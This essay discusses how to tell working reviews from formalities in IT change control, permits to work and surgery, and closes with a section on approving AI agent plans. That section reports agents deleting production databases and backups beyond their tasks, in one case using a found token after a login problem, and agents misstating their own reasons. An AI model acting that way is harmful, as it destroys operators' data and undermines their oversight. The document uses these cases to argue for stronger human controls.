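How a hospital displays the checklist also affects how many items staff cover. Turley and Brindle report that Belgian teams covered fewer items with an electronic checklist than with a paper one, although the raters found no significant difference in communication or engagement. Muensterer and colleagues cite a children's surgery unit where the share of items discussed rose from about half to nearly all after the unit put up laminated posters of the time-out. Posters are cheap and would be worth trying in a room like the one in Copenhagen, where staff could see the list only on a computer. They would help the German teams less, because those teams already covered every item and still missed almost half of the planted errors.

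## Telling a working review from a formality

After the German trial, an auditor cannot take a complete set of signed forms as proof that a review works. Better evidence is usually available. Some is in the files, such as how often reviewers reject proposals and how long they spend on each one. To get the rest, the auditor has to watch a review or go where the work is happening.

### How many proposals reviewers reject or change

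A high approval rate is weak evidence that a review is a formality if most proposals are sound. The change advisory boards in the FCA's review approved over 90 percent of major changes, and only 3.8 percent of major changes caused an incident. Even a perfect board, rejecting only the changes that caused incidents, would have approved about 96 percent.

Two boards with the same approval rate can also differ greatly in how many faulty changes they stop. Suppose each reviews 500 changes, 19 of them faulty, and rejects 15. If all 15 are faulty, the board has stopped 79 percent of the faults. A board that picked its 15 at random would stop fewer than one faulty change on average. Both boards approve 97 percent of changes, so the auditor has to read the rejections and the reasons for them. A board that only ever rejects tickets for blank fields or late submission is checking the paperwork rather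 than the changes themselves.

A low approval rate doesn't prove that a review works, either. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) asked five medical physicists to check 20 radiotherapy plans that software had generated for prostate patients. Four plans had the wrong margin, the extra width that the beam covers around the target. One physicist found all four but also objected to 14 of the 16 correct margins. Colleagues would soon learn to ignore objections from someone who flags 18 of 20 plans.

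Reviewers often change a proposal instead of rejecting it, so the auditor should count changes too, by comparing the submitted version with the one that went ahead. Medical Xpress (2013) reported on "Smart Rounds", a meeting at a New York hospital group that reviews radiotherapy plans in advance. More than one patient in three needed a change to the plan or the treatment schedule, compared with around 5 percent in older studies of similar meetings. The difference may be partly because Smart Rounds also dealt with scheduling, but it shows why no single rate of changes is normal for every review.

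### No rejections in 500 major changes

Some boards in the FCA's review had rejected no changes all year. Suppose one of them reviewed 500 major changes. At a failure rate of 3.8 percent, 19 would be faulty. If half of those faults were visible at the meeting, a board that caught them all would reject nine or ten changes.

Each change then has a 1.9 percent chance of being visibly faulty (0.038 × 0.5). The chance that none of the 500 is visibly faulty is 0.981^500, or about 1 in 15,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the lack of rejections.

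The weakest number here is the half, which is an assumption. The result changes a great deal if fewer faults are visible.

| Share of faults visible at the meeting | Rejections expected | Chance of no rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 | 0.00007 |
| 25% | 4.75 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.39 |

If only one fault in 20 is visible in the tickets, a year without rejections is not evidence that the board's members are inattentive, but even an attentive board would miss most faults. To estimate the visible share, an auditor can mix the original tickets for past failures with tickets for changes that went well, then ask an engineer who does not know the outcomes to pick out the faulty ones.

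The 3.8 percent also covers only changes that passed review. It leaves out any faulty changes that boards stopped, so the share of faulty proposals may have been higher, which would make a year without rejections even harder to explain. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports a similar rate at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where about 5 percent of code changes that reached the live system led to an incident. The organisation's own failure rate is the best figure to use, since a board that has neither rejected nor altered anything cannot have lowered that rate at the meeting.

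A more serious caveat is that faulty changes may never reach the meeting. Engineers who expect the board to ask for a recovery plan will write one beforehand, and a change manager may send weak tickets back. If nine out of ten visible faults are removed this way, the expected number of rejections falls to 0.95, and there is a 39 percent chance of none. The review would still be working well, because it would be removing faults before the meeting. That process should leave withdrawn tickets, revised drafts and messages asking for more detail. An auditor who finds none of these has good reason to doubt that faults were removed early.

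Faults may also cluster. If most of them arise in one badly run project, a year without any is more likely than calculated.

### Time spent on each item

Many radiotherapy departments hold weekly meetings called chart rounds, where doctors review each other's treatment plans. *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* reports an average of about 2.7 minutes per plan, or 7 if the group discusses it. Even without discussion, 40 plans would take about 108 minutes.

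In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds* (2020), Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly slipped plans with simulated errors into chart-round meetings. The doctors caught 55 percent of the clinically significant errors, close to the 54 percent in the German surgical trial. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review that discusses the result, reports that the time spent on a plan and its place in the meeting may both have affected detection.

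An auditor can use the minutes to check whether a board's attention faded during a meeting. If the board raised 12 objections to the first 10 tickets and none to the last 20, its members had probably stopped concentrating, unless the chair had put the difficult tickets first.

To judge whether reviewers spend enough time on each ticket, the auditor should do a few of the checks personally. If looking up a ticket's identifiers in the database takes four minutes, and the log shows that one person approved 30 such tickets in 15 minutes, that person did not look them all up. Long review times are weaker evidence that the checks were done, because a reviewer can leave a ticket open while doing something else.

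### Whether the reviewer looked at the work itself

*Field Review of Permits*, a list of questions from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, asks whether people sign permits in the control room without visiting the site. An auditor can find out by comparing signing times with access records, or by asking the issuer about something not on the form, such as how the crew will reach the valve. For software, the review tool may record whether the reviewer opened the changed files.

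A reviewer can examine the work and still not check the part that is wrong. Two of the five physicists in Court and colleagues' study never commented on a margin in any of the 20 plans, so they missed all four errors. They did check other things, including the prescribed dose, and would honestly have answered yes if asked whether they had reviewed the plan. An auditor therefore needs to ask which parts of the plan the reviewer checked and what they compared them with.

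The physicists did better at checking the dose. Court and colleagues report that the physicists caught 80 percent of the wrong prescriptions, although the detailed results suggest a figure nearer 70, and nobody objected to a correct one. They had a standard dose to compare with the plan. Margins are three-dimensional and awkward to measure on screen, so even the physicists who tried to measure them could not reliably tell correct margins from wrong ones.

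### Copied text and late approvals

Identical wording is reasonable if the jobs are identical, but suspicious if details that should differ are the same, such as when a recovery plan names last month's server or 12 permits in a row show the same gas reading. AIChE asks whether sites rely on generic risk assessments. In Riley and Weyman's survey of chemical companies, 34 percent of respondents said permits ran for the whole day, which saves the issuer from working out how long the job will take. Software can find repeated passages, but someone who knows the work has to decide which ones matter.

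Approvals dated after the work began are easier to interpret. The auditor compares the time of approval with a record that the reviewer did not create, such as a deployment log or the site's gate register. Emergency changes need separate treatment, because organisations often allow people to complete those records afterwards. An ordinary change that went live before anyone approved it had no pre-execution review, even if somebody read the ticket carefully the next day.

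Handwritten times are less reliable, since a person who signs late can write an earlier time. Even an approval given a minute or two before the start may be a formality, because by then the crew is ready with its tools and the issuer may be reluctant to send it away.

### Comparing the record with what people do

In the Copenhagen recordings, nurses ticked about twice as many time-out items as the teams mentioned. A small sample is enough for an auditor to find a gap that large. If an item is ticked on the forms for all of 20 reviews but an observer hears it in only ten, teams probably mention it in between 27 and 73 percent of reviews. The gap may well be wider in reviews that nobody observes.

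Watching reviewers can also show whether they missed a fault or noticed it but failed to stop the work. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes five radiation therapists who checked CT scans, some with planted errors, before software used them for planning. One therapist pointed out every error aloud and understood the danger, but was distracted and approved all the scans. In the approval records, this therapist would look the same as one who noticed nothing. Since the therapist had already spotted the errors, training in how to spot them would not have helped, though a quieter room might have.

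That therapist gave the top score of 5 for confidence, while a colleague who dealt with every error correctly gave 4. With only five people this is an anecdote, but it is a reason not to rely on asking reviewers whether their review works.

### Choosing what to review when time is short

Reviewers who cannot check every item properly can check them all briefly or concentrate on the riskiest. Suppose, with invented figures, that they receive 200 items a day, four of them faulty, and have 240 minutes. If they review every item, they have 1.2 minutes for each, and at that speed they notice 30 percent of the faults, or an average of 1.2 a day.

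If the reviewers check only the riskiest 40 items, they have six minutes for each. Suppose those 40 include three of the faults and the extra time raises detection to 70 percent. The reviewers then catch 2.1 faults a day while checking a fifth of the items.

This depends on the sorting. The reviewers will catch as many faults as before only if the 40 items contain, on average, at least 1.7 of the four faults, or 43 percent. If someone picked the 40 at random, they would contain 0.8 faults on average, and the reviewers would catch 0.56.

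Meta has published figures for software that scores code changes by risk. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 10 percent of changes ranked riskiest by the baseline model included 27.9 percent of those that caused severe faults, and the riskiest half included 84.6 percent. A later paper, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), gives the example of flagging 10 percent of changes and catching 60 percent of those that cause incidents.

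The table applies these rates to the invented workload, on the assumption that detection rises steadily from 30 percent at 1.2 minutes to 70 percent at six minutes, then stops rising.

| Items reviewed | Faults among them | Minutes each | Faults caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Riskiest 40, as assumed above | 3 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 40 at random | 0.8 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Riskiest 20, 2024 model | 1.1 | 12 | 0.8 |
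| Riskiest 100, 2024 model | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Riskiest 20, 2026 example | 2.4 | 12 | 1.7 |

With the 2024 model, reviewing only the riskiest 10 percent of items is worse than glancing at everything. Even perfect reviewers would catch at most 1.1 faults, because the rest are in items they never see. Reviewing the riskiest half is slightly better than reviewing everything. An organisation with a mediocre risk score should therefore use it to drop the safest items, not to pick out a few dangerous ones. For example, Meta's default for code that people write is to allow a change onto its automated route only if it is among the 5 percent with the lowest risk.

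Spending longer on fewer reviews catches more faults only if the extra time improves detection enough. If six minutes raised detection only to 40 percent, reviewing the riskiest 40 would catch 1.2 faults, the same as reviewing everything. The two physicists who never looked at margins would have missed the same errors even with an hour.

Someone should also review a few of the items that the sorting leaves out, because otherwise nobody will know if the sorting stops working. In the example, the other 160 items contain one fault a day. Five of them, chosen at random each day, would take 30 minutes to review and would include a fault about once every 32 days. Monitoring after release is likely to find the other faults sooner, but only after they have done some damage.

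### Why reviews decay

IT, the process industries and surgery share several causes of decay, though not to the same degree.

| Cause | IT change | Permit to work | Surgical time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many items | Long agendas, and more code than colleagues can read | Permits for trivial jobs, and queues at the start of a shift | The same questions before every operation |
| Too many signatures | A board's approval on top of a colleague's | Several people sign the same general statement | Everyone agrees, so each person can rely on the others |
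| Distance from the work | Board members may never have seen the system | Issuers sign in the control room | Small, since the reviewers are in the room |
| Avoiding blame | An approval spreads responsibility for a failure | Issuers ask for more protection than the job needs | A blank box may lead to questions, a false tick rarely does |
| Past success | Months without an outage | Years without a fire | Most staff never see a wrong-site operation |

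When there are many items to review, each gets less time, and people learn that most of the checks are pointless, as when chemical companies required permits for changing light bulbs. Riley and Weyman add that people probably don't study the permit for a job they do often, which puts them in danger when a job looks like the usual one but differs in an important detail.

Extra signatures can weaken a review if each signer relies on the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that three people each catch half of all faults independently. Together they would catch 87.5 percent. If each looks less carefully because there are two others, and catches only 15 percent, together they would catch 39 percent, fewer than one careful person would. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives some reason for concern. It describes a laboratory experiment in which two people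 searched images together for rare targets, and the second person did not improve detection.

Reviewers' distance from the work and their fear of blame reinforce each other. A board member who cannot judge the code can still insist on a complete form, then point to it in their defence if the change fails. When a signature is mainly used to decide who gets the blame, permit issuers also have a reason to add precautions the job does not need, and workers may miss the warning that matters.

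#### When faults become rare

A run of successes weakens a review partly by changing people's attitudes. AIChE uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviation, from her book about the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. People skip a step, nothing bad happens, and eventually skipping it becomes normal. An issuer who has signed 300 permits from the control room without an accident may take that record as evidence that the site visit is unnecessary.

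Even people who are trying hard miss more faults when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the first experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* discusses one explanation, that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. Someone who clicks "approve" all day could develop the same habit.

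Improving the quality of proposals can still reduce the number of faults that get through, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. If half of 1,000 images contain a target, a miss rate of 7 percent means 35 missed targets. If only 1 percent contain one, a miss rate of 30 percent means three of the ten targets are missed. The experiments involved searching pictures, which is a different task from reading a change ticket, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

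### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Planted errors** are the most direct way to measure a review, because the auditor knows how many faults there were to find. Someone has to keep a list of the errors and be ready to stop the work if the review misses one, as the German surgeons did by correcting themselves. In a chemical plant, it would be safer to plant them in a permit for a job that nobody is going to do.

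Twenty planted errors are enough to reveal a very poor review, but not to measure a modest improvement. If reviewers catch 11 of 20, their true detection rate could be from 32 to 77 percent. An organisation would need to plant nearly 90 errors before changing its review process, and as many afterwards, to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 55 to 75 percent.

Planting errors may do less to make reviewers better. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting short periods with many targets and telling people how they had done, which also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection over double screening, in which two people examine each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls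 the tendency to miss rare targets particularly stubborn. Talcott and colleagues suggest that routinely planting errors and shortening meetings would considerably improve chart rounds, but the laboratory results are a reason to test this before relying on it.

**Checklists** look more promising. *Development and validation of a checklist*, which concerns automatically generated radiotherapy plans, cites earlier studies in which checklists improved error detection. Court and colleagues tried less explicit hints, putting the words "NonStandardMargin" in the labels of some plans and later adding a reference outline to others, but neither helped. However, one physicist who had ignored margins started commenting on them after the subject came up. A checklist can remind reviewers to consider margins every time, though it cannot make a difficult measurement easier.

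**Sampling audits** in which the auditor reports the results back to staff have been tested in by far the most trials. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* cites a review of 140 randomised trials in health care. The median gain in compliance with recommended practice was 4.3 percentage points. A quarter of the audits had a relatively large benefit, and another quarter had none or made things worse.

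Feedback improved performance more where performance had been poor, and where a supervisor or colleague gave it more than once, both in writing and in person, with explicit targets and a plan. Most organisations could do the same at low cost. But the trials measured whether clinicians followed recommendations, and an audit could raise compliance without making a review more effective. The auditor should therefore also report how many faults the reviewers caught.

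### Remedies that rest on advice

HSG250, HSE's guidance on permits, advises companies not to require permits for everything, because overuse weakens the system for the jobs that need it. It also advises them to ask only for signatures that add to safety. A company can apply this by asking each signer what they check that nobody else does, and what would make them refuse. If a signer has no answer, the company can probably drop that signature, unless the law requires it.

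The guidance also recommends limiting how many permits one person issues. A site can calculate its limit from the time a proper check takes. If an issuer needs 20 minutes to visit each job and has two hours at the start of the shift, the limit is six permits. Fifteen jobs would need three issuers, or some would have to start later. AIChE also asks whether companies estimate the time for each permit and set a maximum per issuer.

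HSE suggests spreading the work over the day or providing more issuers at busy times. Riley and Weyman warn that more issuers make it harder for each to know the state of the plant. They also found companies where the night shift prepared the next day's permits. A permit prepared at night may be out of date by morning, so somebody still has to check the site before work begins.

HSG250 advises managers who monitor permits, as well as the people who issue them, to visit the site. No trial shows that these visits prevent accidents, but the practical case for them is strong. An audit of the paperwork could not have found the wrong flange at Deer Park, which was visible only at the platform. Some visits should be unannounced and made while the job is in progress, because a completed permit contains little about how the crew worked.

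**Rotating who leads** the review has only indirect support. In the German trial, anaesthetists, who had their own part to speak, caught most of the errors that teams noticed. This supports giving several people something to check, but it does not show that a time-out improves when a different person reads the questions each week. A less experienced leader might also find it harder to get everyone's attention.

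Most of the permit users Riley and Weyman interviewed preferred a single-page form, but 36 percent also complained of too little space to write. Some companies kept the permit to one page and added space by printing it on larger paper, though this didn't reduce the amount to fill in. For hazards and precautions, users preferred a list of prompts with space for their own words. Writing a hazard down takes more thought than ticking a box, so a company that shortens its form should cut routine reminders before written entries.

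Practice on simulated errors could help reviewers who rarely see real ones. Johnson, Schubert and colleagues point out in *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan and Chart Review* that a physicist may check several plans before coming across a significant problem. In a simulated review, physicists can learn what dangerous errors look like without putting a patient at risk.

The physicists in Court and colleagues' study also ranked ideas for preventing margin errors by how well they expected each to work. They put default margins first, because users would then seldom have to type the number, and a warning whenever someone changes the default second. Checklists and automated checks came next. Warnings in the user guide came last, because many people don't read it.

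## Approving an AI agent's plan

Approving an AI agent's plan is much like approving a change ticket or signing a permit. But agents work under different conditions from engineers, fitters and surgeons, so some of the older practices carry over better than others.

### What is different about agents

The most obvious difference is volume. A person supervising ten agents that each submit six plans an hour has one minute for each plan. Corrections add to the reading. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), developers said that after asking an agent to fix one thing, they had to review all its code again because it might have changed something else. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents generate actions and explanations faster than people can meaningfully review them.

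The agent writes both the plan and its justification. Engineers do this too in change tickets, but a colleague can ask them why they chose a method and will usually learn the real reason. An agent's answer is more text from the same model, and it may not give the real reason for the plan. One developer in the interviews estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 percent of the time, and said it sounded so confident that he could not tell when.

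Mitchell and colleagues also raise a longer-term risk. Developers may train agents on which plans people approve. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, this training will favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that are correct. Mitchell and colleagues have not shown that this has happened.

Nobody may issue a permit to themselves, but the person who approves an agent's plan is often the one who asked for the work. They know what they want, so they can tell when a plan won't achieve it. But they also want the job done, and if their request contained a mistake, a plan that repeats it will look right to them. In Atlassian's deletion, the team that requested the work supplied the wrong identifiers.

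Other differences make the approver's job easier. Someone has to walk to a valve to check it, but a program can often look up a fact about a computer system in less than a second. For every plan, it can find out which server an agent has connected to, how many records a query selects or when the last backup finished, though it will only check the facts that somebody told it to check.

Many digital steps are also reversible. A developer can return to an earlier version of a file, and a company can restore deleted records from a backup. But nobody can recall a sent email or a leaked password, and a backup doesn't help if the agent can delete it too. In February 2026 an agent wiped the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, including two and a half years of students' homework and all the automated backup snapshots. The developer responsible, who writes as alexeyondata, describes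 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* getting the data back after about 24 hours with help from Amazon's cloud support.

The software he was using has one command to show the planned changes and another to apply them. He had let the agent run both instead of reviewing the plan himself. In the online discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), a reader objected that the whole point of having two commands is to check the plan before applying it.

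### How developers check agents now

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. All of the developers used agents for professional work at least once a week. They set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent may never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They reviewed what the agent produced but rarely watched it work, partly because they divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately.

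The developers found it hard to know how much detail to give an agent when planning, since it could miss requirements that a colleague would take for granted. Many put a lot of effort into the plan because they expected to save time on the review. One found that correcting an agent in the middle of a job did not work, so she stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

At least five of the 17 treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent then did. One said he did not follow the steps in between: "I just look at the plan". This is reasonable only if the agent follows the plan. The crew at Deer Park had a valid permit when they opened the wrong flange, and some of the fitters Riley and Weyman interviewed would probably have carried on with a job that differed from their permit.

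Several developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but incorrect code can pass tests too. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 100 software tasks and made five changes in each, so that the code still passed all the existing tests but no longer did what its documentation described. For example, a program that was supposed to count only exact answers as correct also accepted answers with a similar meaning. They then asked eight AI models to find the 500 changes. None scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any of the three measures, even with a tool that organised the evidence for them.

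Because Sun and colleagues chose changes that the tests would miss, their results do not show how common such changes are. The interviews are also limited, because twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so someone who reads only the plan misses more of the work.

### Amazon's outages

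The best-known reports of a company adding human approval after AI-related outages are about Amazon, which disputes part of them. In December 2025, a service that shows customers their cloud costs failed in one region. The Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make changes. Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and that the same could have happened with any tool or with manual work. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

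Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, citing the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon called such reports false and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers did not need senior approval. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI.

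According to a later article in Fortune (2026), an internal document originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. NDTV describes a further measure, a 90-day programme of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 of the most important retail systems.

Amazon has confirmed the peer review for production access but denies the rule about senior engineers. None of these accounts covers whether outages became less frequent afterwards. The case shows that a highly automated company thought another person's review was worth the delay, but it doesn't show that the review works.

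### A plan to delete inactive accounts

The following example is invented. An online language school wants to remove accounts that nobody has used for two years. Its production database has a test copy, which a program recreates from it every Sunday. A manager asks an agent to delete the inactive accounts, and the agent submits this plan:

1. Connect to the accounts database.
2. Find the inactive accounts.
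3. Delete them and any related data.
4. Verify that the deletion succeeded.

The agent adds that the operation is safe because it has tested the query and a recent backup exists. The plan does not specify which of the two databases it applies to, or define "inactive". A busy manager might well approve it anyway, because it is clearly written and in a sensible order.

The procedure below takes six practices from the older fields, in the order an approver would need them. A practice's transfer to AI agent plans is "supported" if measurements from similar work back it, "plausible" if accidents or experiments elsewhere give good reason to expect it to help, and "untested" if it rests mainly on advice.

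| Step | Older practice | Main evidence | Transfer to agent plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by harm and reversibility | Types of IT change, permits only for hazardous jobs | Risk scores for code changes pick out many of those that later cause faults | Supported |
| Name exact targets | Equipment numbers on permits, marks on patients | Accidents in which people or scripts acted on the wrong thing | Plausible |
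| Check claims against the live system | Testing closed valves for leaks, comparing a patient with the records | Physicists found wrong doses more reliably than wrong margins, because they had a standard dose to compare | Plausible |
| Bring in a second person for the gravest steps | Separate people issue and accept a permit | Mostly advice, and a second searcher did not help in one laboratory experiment | Untested |
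| Enforce hold points before irreversible actions | No incision before the time-out, no pipe opening without a permit | Accidents in which people went past a stop that nothing enforced | Plausible |
| Confirm the end state | Hand-back, counting sponges | Leaks after maintenance | Plausible |

The procedure as a whole is untested.

#### Sort by harm and reversibility

For each step in the plan, somebody has to decide how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it in time. Assessing each step is better than assessing the plan as a whole, because a plan with 40 harmless lookups may also contain one deletion. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents calls for human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when an agent behaves unusually, and at limits the user has set.

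The agent should not rate its own steps, for the same reason that an organisation should not rely on engineers alone to rate their own changes. The school could instead use a fixed rule, such as putting any command that deletes from production in the highest category. The agent could then search for inactive accounts without asking anyone, and the manager would have more time to review the deletion.

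Meta's experience shows that software can rank code changes by risk reasonably well. A rule about deletions is simpler and needs no prediction, but it will miss damage from a step that looks harmless.

#### Name exact targets

"The accounts database" could mean the production database or the test copy, and the two are hard to tell apart by their contents. On Tuesday, a search for people who have not visited the website for two years finds 41,380 accounts in production and 41,212 in the test copy made on Sunday. A manager who expects about 41,000 would accept either number.

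To tell the two databases apart, the school needs something that the weekly copy does not carry over, such as the address of the server. The age of the newest account would also work, because people sign up for the production site all day while the test copy gets no new accounts until Sunday. A label inside each database would not work, because the copy would transfer the label "production" to the test database.

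The plan should also list the exact accounts the agent will delete. If it contains only a search rule, the agent may delete accounts the manager never saw, because the rule can return different results each time it runs. The agent can save the account identifiers to a file and calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Prisma, which makes database software, has a command that works similarly, in that approval covers only the destructive operations listed in the current plan.

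#### Check the plan's claims against the live system

The agent claimed that it had tested the query and that a recent backup existed. A separate program should look up when the last backup finished and whether the agent's login could delete it. Somebody should also restore part of the backup, because a backup file can exist and still be unusable.

The claim about the test is harder to judge. Running the query on the copy shows that it works without an error, but not that it finds the right people. In this example, 3,150 of the 41,380 accounts belong to students who use only the phone app, which records their visits in a different table. A program could find all of these accounts by comparing the list with the app's records, but someone would first have to think of checking the app.

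An approver who has not thought of this error may still find it by opening some accounts at random. About 7.6 percent of the accounts on the list belong to active students, so a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 98 percent of the time, and a sample of 20 would do so 79 percent of the time. Sampling is much worse at finding rare mistakes. If the list included a single account that the payment software needs, a sample of 50 would contain it about once in 830 attempts, so the school should protect such accounts with an automatic rule.

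These checks have to use the system itself, not a description of it. In the one incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Checking the advice against the same wiki would probably not have revealed the error.

#### Bring in a second person for the gravest steps

At the school, the manager wrote the request, so someone else should approve the deletion. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not be someone who benefits from the approval. The head of student support would be a good choice, since that team would have to deal with students who lost their accounts.

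Both people could still make the same mistake if they read the same summary, so the second person should have the original request and access to the database as well as the plan. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's. The head of support might write, "About 35,000 accounts, nobody who has used the app." The manager would then have to explain why the agent's list is longer, and the question about the app would come up before anyone deleted anything.

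One developer in the interviews gave the same instructions to two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Comparing the agents can reveal a random slip by one of them, but it may not reveal a mistake in the instructions. If the instructions say "inactive on the website", for example, both agents may leave out the app.

There is little evidence for requiring a second approver. The two reviewers may rely on each other to catch problems, and no experiment has compared one approver with two for agent plans. A second approval also takes up another person's time, so it should be kept for actions that could do serious and lasting damage.

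#### Enforce hold points before irreversible actions

A plan can include the line "wait for approval before deleting", but the school depends on the agent to follow it. The note on the Deer Park permit, which required an operator at each pipe opening, had the same weakness. To enforce the hold point, the school can give the agent a login that can read the database but not change it. When the second person approves the list, a separate program issues a temporary login that can delete only the accounts in the approved file. If the checksum has changed, the program does not issue the login, and approval has to start again.

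Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose an architecture of this kind. Software between the agents and their tools checks each relevant action against a set of permissions and pauses when a person has to decide, so the limits do not depend on the agents restraining themselves. Their prototype demonstrates the main mechanisms. It shows that blocking actions this way is technically feasible, but it does not show how well people decide once the agent has stopped.

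An accident in April 2026 shows why the block has to cover actions outside the plan. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, had given an agent a routine task in its staging environment, according to Tom's Hardware. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database and recent backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command removed everything and caused a 30-hour outage.

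The company later recovered the data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that the agent had found an access token that staff did not know could be used to delete the database, and cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot itself. If the account is right, a manager could have approved a good plan for the staging task without preventing the deletion, because the deletion would not have been in the plan. A login that could not reach production would have prevented the accident even if nobody had read the plan.

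#### Confirm the end state

When the agent reports that it has finished, somebody has to check the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, recommends comparing the system's observed state with the goal instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. An agent that had deleted the inactive accounts from the test copy could truthfully report that the deletion had worked, even though all of them were still in production.

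After the deletion, a separate program should confirm that every identifier on the approved list is gone, that all the other accounts from before the deletion still exist, and that the test copy is unchanged. This is similar to walking the whole line after a hand-back. The total number of accounts is a poor check because new students sign up while the deletion is running.

### The plan after these checks

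An approvable version of the plan is longer, but most of it consists of facts that a program can check:

1. Connect to server db-7, the production database, with a login that can only read. Confirm the server's address and that the newest account is less than an hour old.
2. Select the accounts with no visit to the website or the app since 10 November 2024. Expected number: 38,230. Save the identifiers in a file and record its checksum.
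3. Copy these accounts and their linked records to storage that the agent cannot change. Restore 100 of them to an empty database and compare them with the originals.
4. Hold. The head of student support checks the list and releases step 5.
5. Disable the accounts for 30 days without deleting anything. Reactivate any account whose owner asks for it, and remove it from the list.
6. Hold. The head of student support checks the shortened list and releases the deletion.
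7. Delete 100 accounts and check the result, then continue in batches of 5,000. Stop if a batch affects any account that is not on the list.
8. Have a separate program compare the production database and the test copy with the approved list.

Disabling the accounts first lets the school undo most of the job. It may also reveal mistakes that both approvers missed. If they had left the 3,150 app users on the list, many of those students would have complained within days, and the school could have reactivated their accounts.

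Each of the three older practices would have caught different faults in the original plan. The table is a judgement based on how the practices work, since nobody has tested them on this job.

| Fault | IT change review | Permit to work | Surgical time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has connected to the wrong database | Probably missed, unless the ticket includes a lookup of the server | Caught if someone checks the connection just before the first deletion | Caught if someone reads the server's name from the screen and not from the plan |
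| The list includes students who use only the app | Caught if a reviewer knows how the app records visits | Missed, because the permit would describe the wrong list accurately | Missed, because the request, the plan and the list all agree |
| Nobody has tried to restore the backup | Probably caught, since a ticket needs a recovery plan | Caught if the permit lists the backup as a precaution | Missed, unless the checklist has a question about it |
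| Another team is moving the database that night | Probably caught when the board looks at the schedule | Caught if the two permits refer to each other | Probably missed |
| A student returns after the approval | Missed, because it has not happened yet | Caught if someone checks the conditions again before work restarts | Caught if the time-out includes a new search just before the deletion |

The faulty list is the hardest to catch because it came from an unclear request and every later step was consistent with that request. The case of the patient who lost a thyroid gland after a laboratory mix-up is similar. A change review has the best chance of finding the faulty list because the reviewers can include people from other teams, but only if one of them knows about the app and has time to read the query.

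The time-out might also miss the error, as the German surgical teams missed many of the errors planted for them. If the manager reads out the server's name and asks whether everyone agrees, people may well say yes without looking at the screen.

### Osprey and AgentClick

The Advanced Light Source in California is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. Its control room uses an agent built with the Osprey software (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025). Osprey produces a complete plan before the agent acts, whereas many agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Each step in the plan lists the information it needs from earlier steps. An operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps before the agent carries out any of them. The operator can turn off this review, but every step that controls the accelerator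 still needs human approval.

In the published demonstration, a user asked the agent to study the insertion devices, which are rows of magnets with an adjustable gap between them. The agent had to find the largest and smallest gaps used over three days, then move each device through that range and back while measuring the beam's height. It had to choose the right variables from more than 10,000, retrieve the old readings, write a program for the measurement and plot the results.

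The plan had 30 positions in each direction, with a five-second wait and about one second of measurements at each, so the movement would take around six minutes per device. An expert would normally need a couple of hours to prepare such a task. The agent completed the task, and the results showed that the beam stayed stable.

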